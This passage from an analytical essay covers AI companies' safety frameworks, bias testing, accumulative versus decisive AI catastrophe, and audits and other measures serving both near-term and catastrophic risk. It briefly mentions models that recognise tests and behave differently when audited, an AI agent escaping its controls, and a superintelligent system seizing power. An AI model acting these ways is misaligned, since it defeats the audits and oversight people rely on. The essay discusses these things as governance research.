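Like OpenAI's framework, most others have no trigger for discrimination, according to Silva and Oduro, who rely on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. A model could work worse for one racial group, or put Black people at a disadvantage in housing or employment, without crossing any threshold that obliges its developer to act. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions: NVIDIA, a chip maker, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Both companies cover discrimination, but neither has a threshold for it like the one OpenAI has for cyberattacks.

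*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out NVIDIA's rules. It lists "at-scale discrimination" as one of four hazards that frontier models may present, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation. NVIDIA rates each product on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings places it in one of five classes. A frontier model goes in the top class because nobody can define in advance everything it can do, and an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve it. Silva and Oduro are therefore wrong to write that discrimination "escalates" to this review, since a frontier model would go to the committee even if it treated every group equally.

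Simpler products get much less scrutiny. NVIDIA rates a recommendation engine as a class 1 capability and financial services as a class 2 use, one step above retail and entertainment. A basic lending tool could therefore fall into class 2, where engineers only have to document their test results.

NVIDIA also gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

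Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and the other four terms from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. Suppose a team rates bias in a hiring model as highly probable (4), permanent in its effects (2), gradual (0.5), hard to detect (1) and uniform (1). The score is 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1), or 20. The same bias with an instantaneous onset would score 32, so the formula, like OpenAI's fifth criterion, gives more weight to sudden harms. But a catastrophe rated very improbable (1) can score no more than 16, even with the maximum on every other term. The formula has no term for how many people a hazard would hurt or how badly, so a biased hiring model can outrank a pandemic. NVIDIA puts little weight on the exact numbers and uses them to compare risks. It wrote in 2025 that it was not developing any frontier models, so the committee's review of one was still hypothetical.

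Cohere (2025) comes closer to setting a real trigger. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* rates the likelihood and severity of four example harms among business customers. The only one with a plain "High" for both is discrimination caused by a model that summarises résumés for hiring managers. Malware and child abuse material rate at least as high on severity but low on likelihood, because businesses usually control what their staff do with the software.

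Cohere also rejects the approach most other developers take, preferring to test for risks that people can already observe or measure. It argues that research on catastrophic capabilities is immature, and that studies of biological risk look at access to information but ignore the other steps an attacker would need to complete. The break-in at Hugging Face has since weakened Cohere's objection, at least for cyberattacks.

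Before Cohere launches a model, its rules require tests to show "no significant regressions" from versions it has already released. A new model that was clearly more biased than the last one would have to wait while Cohere investigated and fixed the problem. But the rule compares a model only with its predecessors, so a model that is just as biased as they were can still be released. Cohere doesn't define "significant", and a series of small declines could add up to a large one if each comparison is with the latest version.

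### What the bias tests measure

Developers usually publish the results of such tests in the report that accompanies a new model, called a system card or model card. NVIDIA recommends two public tests, BBQ and BOLD, and Cohere runs BOLD on new versions and publishes the results.

BOLD gives a model the opening words of sentences about people of different races, genders, religions and professions, and software checks whether the continuations are more hostile towards some groups. BBQ asks questions that invite a stereotype. For example, a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old are waiting for a job interview, and the model must say which of them is bad with computers. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The usual bias score for such questions is

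bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers among the wrong ones − 1)

If a model gets 980 of 1,000 questions right and 15 of its 20 mistakes follow the stereotype, the score is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. A score of zero means the model either made no mistakes or followed the stereotype in exactly half of them.

A low bias score on BBQ is weak evidence that a model will treat job applicants fairly. BBQ lets the model answer that it can't tell, whereas software that ranks applicants has to put someone first. A model could avoid every stereotype in the test and still favor applicants with certain names when it ranks résumés.

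Neither NVIDIA nor Cohere sets a pass mark for these tests. NVIDIA's committee could refuse a model because of a bad result, and Cohere would have to deal with a result much worse than the last one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not include bias among the capabilities it tracks, so no score on a bias test can trigger it. Managers could still delay a model over bias, but the framework wouldn't require them to.

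### Does a missing threshold matter?

Developers can reply that a framework for catastrophes isn't meant to cover everything they do. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with many less severe harms, and that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Bias also depends on how a customer uses a model. Cohere points out that the same model poses different risks in a company's internal software and in a public chatbot, so the team responsible for a product may be better able to judge those risks than the people who test the underlying model. Discrimination law still applies to employers, whatever software they buy.

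Usage policies are another safeguard. According to ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms of service, Cohere forbids customers to use its models for automated decisions about individuals in fields such as hiring, lending and insurance. The ban exempts back-office work such as summarising documents. The policy may therefore allow a model to summarise résumés for a manager who makes the final choice, although Cohere's own framework rates the risk of discrimination in that use as high. When customers run the model on their own computers, Cohere can't monitor for violations and relies on them to do so.

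Silva and Oduro answer that thresholds decide when a company must act, and that frameworks also influence which tests researchers build and which research gets funded. A harm without a threshold is at a disadvantage in all three. Astra offers some support. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. Nothing in its framework would have forced a similar pause over bias. An employee who wanted one would have had to argue against a launch date without a written rule to cite.

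The case is an imperfect test, though, because OpenAI cited both the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for slowing down. It also said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. Companies sometimes stop for reasons their thresholds don't cover, particularly after a public failure. A biased model could also cause such a failure, but people would have to notice the bias first.

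A developer could set a threshold for bias that restricts one use of a model without halting the whole model. For example, it could promise not to sell a model for hiring if the model ranked identical applications differently by more than a stated margin, and to publish the result. This would avoid the problem behind the best argument against a bias threshold, which is that a strict limit would stop nearly every model. The same argument counts against an outright ban on biased software. The choice of margin would be open to dispute, but so is OpenAI's choice of what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice with a biological weapon, and the company still set a threshold there.

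## Are the two kinds of risk connected, and which measures serve both?

Developers' thresholds apply to one capability at a time, so they don't account for harms that become dangerous only in combination. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that such a combination of harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. If so, some work on present harms also addresses existential risk.

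### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Most writing on existential risk from AI is about decisive catastrophes, in which a single event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing power, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Toby Ord makes this part of the definition, calling an existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history". In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions until they collapse permanently under a shock they would once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission does much damage.

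In the decisive scenario, one system starts the damage and can reach almost every part of society. Each gain makes the next easier, because as it acquires more computers it can plan better ways to acquire still more. In the accumulative scenario, many ordinary systems damage separate parts of society, such as markets, elections and courts, and the damage spreads through the connections between them.

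Whether small harms add up depends on how fast society recovers from them. Suppose AI does one point of new damage to public trust every month, and a share *a* of all earlier damage remains from one month to the next. The total then approaches

1/(1 − a)

Suppose each month brings a shock that adds 1 point of damage. If half the accumulated damage remains from one month to the next, the total never exceeds 2 points. If 90% remains, it approaches 10. A society whose institutions fail at 8 points is safe in the first case, but in the second its institutions fail in the sixteenth month. Real societies are far less regular than this example, but an official worried about accumulation would still need to know how long the damage from each incident lasts as well as how bad it was.

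### One accumulative path

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots break out among people who long ago stopped believing official information. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

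Present harms contribute most to this scenario by destroying trust. That part of the path has steps that researchers could check.

| Step | Evidence that it is under way | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes and unexplained decisions make people distrust institutions | Trust falls further in places with more of them than in otherwise similar places | Trust falls equally everywhere, or fell before the systems arrived |
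| The lost trust does not return | Recovery takes longer after each scandal | Trust soon returns to its earlier level |
| Distrust weakens the response to emergencies | Fewer people follow evacuation or health advice where trust has fallen | People follow the advice anyway |
| Failures spread from one sector to another | A power cut disrupts more banks and hospitals than an equally large one did ten years earlier | Backup systems contain the failure |

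A survey showing that trust has fallen would not be enough, because low wages and political scandals also reduce trust. Evidence for the first step alone would also be insufficient, because a distrustful society can stay stable for a long time. Kasirzadeh doesn't claim to have sufficient evidence. She calls for simulations and for monitoring that would show when disruptions approach a dangerous level. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one. That may be right, but it could mean only that nobody knows how likely either route is.

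One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere within weeks. But most economies recovered, and an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, so the pandemic supports only her claim that disruption can spread quickly. She also offers a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that humanity could survive. This version is easier to defend, and such a catastrophe would be bad enough to justify the monitoring.

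### Why most present harms matter for other reasons

Most present harms probably don't lead to larger ones. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. If a judge detains a defendant because of a wrong risk score, the defendant loses months of his life whether or not his detention weakens the state.

Treating such harms mainly as steps towards collapse would also distort priorities. Fake videos before an election can unsettle a whole country, while a program that wrongly refuses loans to a small minority may unsettle nobody outside it. An official who ranked harms by their contribution to collapse would put the loan refusals near the bottom, and lower still for a smaller or less powerful minority, which is the kind of reasoning that equality law exists largely to prevent.

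Some catastrophic risks also don't depend on present social harms. A model that helps one person make a pathogen is dangerous even in a country with excellent courts and high public trust. The accumulative hypothesis therefore gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about some present harms, especially manipulation and insecure infrastructure, but it cannot by itself justify work on discrimination. The two camps have to cooperate mostly on measures that both find useful, whatever the causes of the harms.

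### Proposals for cooperation

Researchers began proposing such cooperation years before the open letters of 2023. Their proposals differ mainly in how much the two camps would have to agree on.

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) proposes uniting everyone who cares about AI's effects on society, now or later, in one "societalist" faction, opposed to the "intellectualists" who build AI for its own sake. Societalists would try to make concern for society normal among AI researchers, study technical problems that affect both current and future systems, and help governments acquire expertise in AI. Baum suggests starting with near-term issues because researchers and officials already take them seriously. He expects the habit of asking about social effects, once formed, to last until more powerful systems arrive, much as norms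 against slavery and racism have lasted.

Baum cites a 2016 paper on preventing unintended harm from AI systems as an example of technical work that serves both concerns. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, said people from both camps had praised it. But the distinction between societalists and intellectualists has become less useful since 2018, because the leading developers now say they are building AI for the benefit of humanity, which would put almost everyone on Baum's side. Baum also mentions a law general enough to outlast changes in technology, such as one requiring developers to choose the design that is "more beneficial to society", but Northpointe and ProPublica could both have accepted that law and still disagreed about COMPAS.

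In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that people who worry about AI's long-term risks and people who work on its present harms each have selfish reasons to use the other's work. The first group should pay attention to the present because the research directions, policies and collaborations that people choose now could affect long-term outcomes. A government that gets used to buying welfare software it can't inspect, for example, will struggle to demand inspection of more dangerous systems. According to Bristow and colleagues, both groups already fear that early design flaws will become hard to reverse. People who work on present harms could also use the other group's forecasts and its plans for unexpected developments. But research papers in either field that seriously discuss the other are still rare.

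Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask people concerned with either kind of risk to agree only on policies. They borrow Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which judges agree on a ruling but not on the theory behind it. A rule requiring developers to keep records of what their systems do could win support in the same way from legislators who disagree about the risk of extinction. One might vote for it so that rejected job applicants can prove discrimination, and another so that investigators can reconstruct how an AI agent escaped its controls.

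Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle, may only be a stopgap, and may rest on principles too vague to achieve much. The summit declarations, which promise "inclusive" AI, have that last problem. An agreement is most likely to break down when money runs short, because the two legislators would then have to decide whose records an inspector reads first, and their reasons would matter again.

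Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, focus on how people argue about AI risk. They distinguish evaluating a particular risk, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, from the politics of risk, such as whether a company benefits from talking about pathogens. In the dispute over TESCREAL, people have confused the two by treating a speaker's motives as evidence about the danger. Sætra and Danaher fear that without better discussion, nobody will manage either kind of risk properly. Their distinction is compatible with all the other proposals, but a minister couldn't use it alone to decide which measure to adopt.

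### Who sets the terms

Cooperation can also benefit one side at the other's expense. In a July 2023 editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?", the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson wrote that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from their current products. They considered the prevailing technical research agenda inadequate and wanted it to also cover the people and institutions around AI systems. Any merger of the two fields raises the same concern, because if most of the money comes from people who fear catastrophe, a joint programme may study bias only where it resembles a problem they already work on.

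Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation on shared problems but warn of a similar danger, that one community will mention the other's concerns as cover without changing its own methods or priorities. They also think some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values, which a healthy field should keep. The British institute, whose remit at first included bias, is a cautionary example.

Staying separate doesn't protect a field either. Britain's equality commission never merged with a safety institute, yet its budget has lost much of its value over the past decade. A joint body with a separate budget for each concern would be harder to take over than one with a single budget, and campaigners would more easily notice if a government cut either budget.

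### Outside audits as a shared measure

People concerned about bias and people concerned about catastrophic risk both want outside audits, in which independent experts check what companies say about their systems. But an audit of hiring software for unequal error rates has very different requirements from a test for dangerous capabilities.

| | Audit for unequal error rates | Test for dangerous capabilities |
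|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the software wrongly reject qualified people from one group more often? | Could a determined user get serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack? |
| Access | The finished product as employers use it, and their hiring records | The model before release, with its safeguards switched on and off |
| Data | Applicants' group, their scores, and some measure of who was qualified | Difficult tasks the model has not seen, some of them too dangerous to publish |
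| Expertise | Statistics, discrimination law, knowledge of the job | Biology, cybersecurity, skill at drawing out hidden abilities |
| Timing | During use, and again when the applicants or the software change | Before release, and again after major updates |
| Power to act | Make the employer or seller correct the software or stop using it | Make the developer delay the release or add safeguards |

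Getting data is often the biggest obstacle to the bias audit. Many employers don't record applicants' race, and European data protection law restricts the use of such information. Employers also never learn how well the people they rejected would have done the job, so auditors may have to submit matched applications or compare how often each group gets an interview. An auditor also needs records of about 1,090 qualified applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongful rejection rates of 20% and 25% at the usual standard of statistical significance. A small employer may never have that many, so a regulator would have to combine records from several customers of the same software company.

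Tests for dangerous capabilities look for a rare success rather than a difference between averages. If testers try 100 times to get a model to complete an attack and fail every time, the true success rate could still be about 3%, which is too high if thousands of people will try. Testers therefore need more attempts, better methods, or access to a version of the model without safeguards, which shows what the model can do if somebody removes or evades them. A bias auditor can usually work without such access, because the product that employers use is the one that affects applicants.

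Both kinds of auditor need to know whether a test measures what they think it does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this concern in both fields. One ethics paper they quote says that many benchmarks lack "a clear definition of what they claim to measure". A safety paper warns that a tool for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be picking up features such as the word "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the two fields' largest opportunity to work together is in developing a joint account of what tests can and cannot establish. Models that recognise tests are another shared problem. For example, a model could treat matched job applications more carefully than real ones if it detected that an auditor had sent them.

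One audit regime could therefore share a good deal:

- **Independence:** a public body licenses the auditors and assigns them, so that companies can't choose a lenient one.
- **Access:** the law lets auditors demand records and protects them from being sued for testing a product.
- **Reporting:** every auditor states what they tested, what the company withheld, and how uncertain the result is.
- **Follow-up:** the company must answer each finding by a deadline, and a regulator can act if it doesn't.

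A single regime for both kinds of risk would need separate specialists and pass marks for each. A virologist, for example, doesn't have the expertise to decide how large a gap in rejection rates the law should tolerate. The regime would also need different publication rules, because a bias audit can usually be published almost in full, unlike a report on a biological weapon.

If safety and bias are regulated separately, it may be nobody's job to check whom a safety filter blocks by mistake. A safety tester checks whether the filter blocks dangerous requests, and a bias auditor checks how hiring software treats applicants. A joint regime could fill this gap, because auditors who shared their test results could compare how the model treats different groups with the filter on and off.

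### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reporting is easier to share, since one office could receive reports of both an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers and a benefits program that wrongly cut off payments. That office would also be well placed to watch for harms that accumulate. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI development, alongside a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that spread between banks.

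A reporting system designed for catastrophes can easily miss discrimination. A rejected applicant usually sees only her own rejection, whereas a break-in happens on a particular day and leaves evidence. To catch discrimination, the office receiving reports would have to count statistical patterns as incidents and accept reports from outsiders such as unions and researchers. People who work on bias may need to press for this themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at papers that seriously try to connect the two fields and found that 13 of the 38 from AI safety discuss public oversight, including audits and incident reports, but only 1 of the 21 from AI ethics does.

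Whistleblower protection serves both concerns if the law defines the danger broadly. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it would not cover an engineer who reports that the model her company sells ranks Black applicants lower. Other laws might protect her, but she would have to work out which ones before she risked speaking up. A law covering reports of any serious illegal harm from an AI system would spare her that work and cost little more to run.

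### Where the measures conflict

Some measures against one kind of risk make the other worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues (2021) that a system is harder to train if it must both resist attack and protect privacy than if it must do only one. Most of the conflicts in policy are less mathematical than this one.

The sharpest conflict is over releasing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers. Open release lets researchers look for bias without the developer's permission, and lets people adapt a model to a language the developer ignored. Kapoor and colleagues, quoted by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, add that users of open models are less exposed if a company changes its strategy. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights once others have copied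 them.

This conflict is more serious for some models than others. The case for releasing a model's weights openly is strong if the model gives no meaningful help with weapons. If it does, the developer could instead give approved researchers supervised access, which would preserve much of the benefit for bias research but do less for a small company in Kenya that wants to build a product without depending on an American supplier. The developer could also release the weights later, once better defences exist or testers have learned more about the danger, and such a company might accept that delay.

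Secrecy about dangerous findings causes a similar problem. A tester who discovers how to make a model design a pathogen should not publish the method, but outsiders then can't check the result. A reasonable compromise is to publish who ran the test and whether the model passed, and to show the details only to a few cleared experts. For people who work on present harms, the larger danger is that companies will also keep findings about bias secret. Knowing that a program rejects women more often than men doesn't help anyone build a weapon, so a company that calls such a result too sensitive to release is probably protecting itself.

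Monitoring can catch users who ask for help with attacks, but it invades the privacy of everyone else. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them want help with a biological weapon. A monitoring program that catches 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand will be right. If the program wrongly flags one group's messages more often than another's, that group will make up more than its share of the 100,000, as in the COMPAS dispute.

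Whether 100,000 mistakes are tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. They may be tolerable if they help stop an attack and the chatbot merely declines to answer one question, but not if the company passes people's names to the police. Monitoring meant to prevent a decisive catastrophe could also make an accumulative one more likely. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken.

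Licensing would let a government block developers with poor safeguards, but the cost would fall hardest on small companies. If testing, security and lawyers cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 50% for one that takes in $10 million. Fewer companies would then control the most capable models, which is one of the present harms that "Stochastic Parrots" criticised. Supervisors might welcome this because they would have fewer developers to inspect.

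SB 53 exempts small companies from its main duties, but this solves only part of the problem, because a small company can also release a dangerous model. Licences could instead depend on what a model can do, with the state paying to test models from developers below a certain size. That would cost public money, but it would remove the main reason to choose between controlling dangerous models and protecting competition.

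### Safety filters and dialect

Filters that block harmful language can wrongly block people who speak a particular dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that programs trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author was African American. The bias came partly from how people had labelled the tweets. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

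Filtering a language model's output can have a similar effect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that common methods for making a model less toxic also made it less useful to people writing in African American English. The methods had learned to associate the dialect itself, and mentions of minority groups, with toxicity. In the same year, Weidinger and colleagues, quoted by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, reported that methods for reducing toxic speech had been found to bias models against marginalised groups.

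Those results come from older and much weaker systems than today's chatbots. More recently, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. The reward models matched human preferences less well for text in African American English, with accuracy about 4% lower on average, and often scored such text below equivalent text in mainstream English. A chatbot trained with these models could learn to treat the dialect as a fault. This is evidence that bias continues in a newer method, but it doesn't show that current chatbots refuse harmless requests more often when people write in the dialect.

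The evidence also has limited bearing on catastrophic risk, because most of these filters target insults and hate speech. Those are present harms, so the conflict is largely between two ways of protecting the same people. A filter for biological weapons screens for technical content, so its mistakes are more likely to affect biology students than speakers of a dialect. It could still work less well in languages with little training data, where the UN panel found that safeguards are weaker.

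Developers could cheaply find out whether current chatbots refuse harmless requests more often in one dialect than the other by sending the same kinds of request in both and counting the refusals. About 3,800 requests in each dialect would usually be enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 3% from one of 2%.
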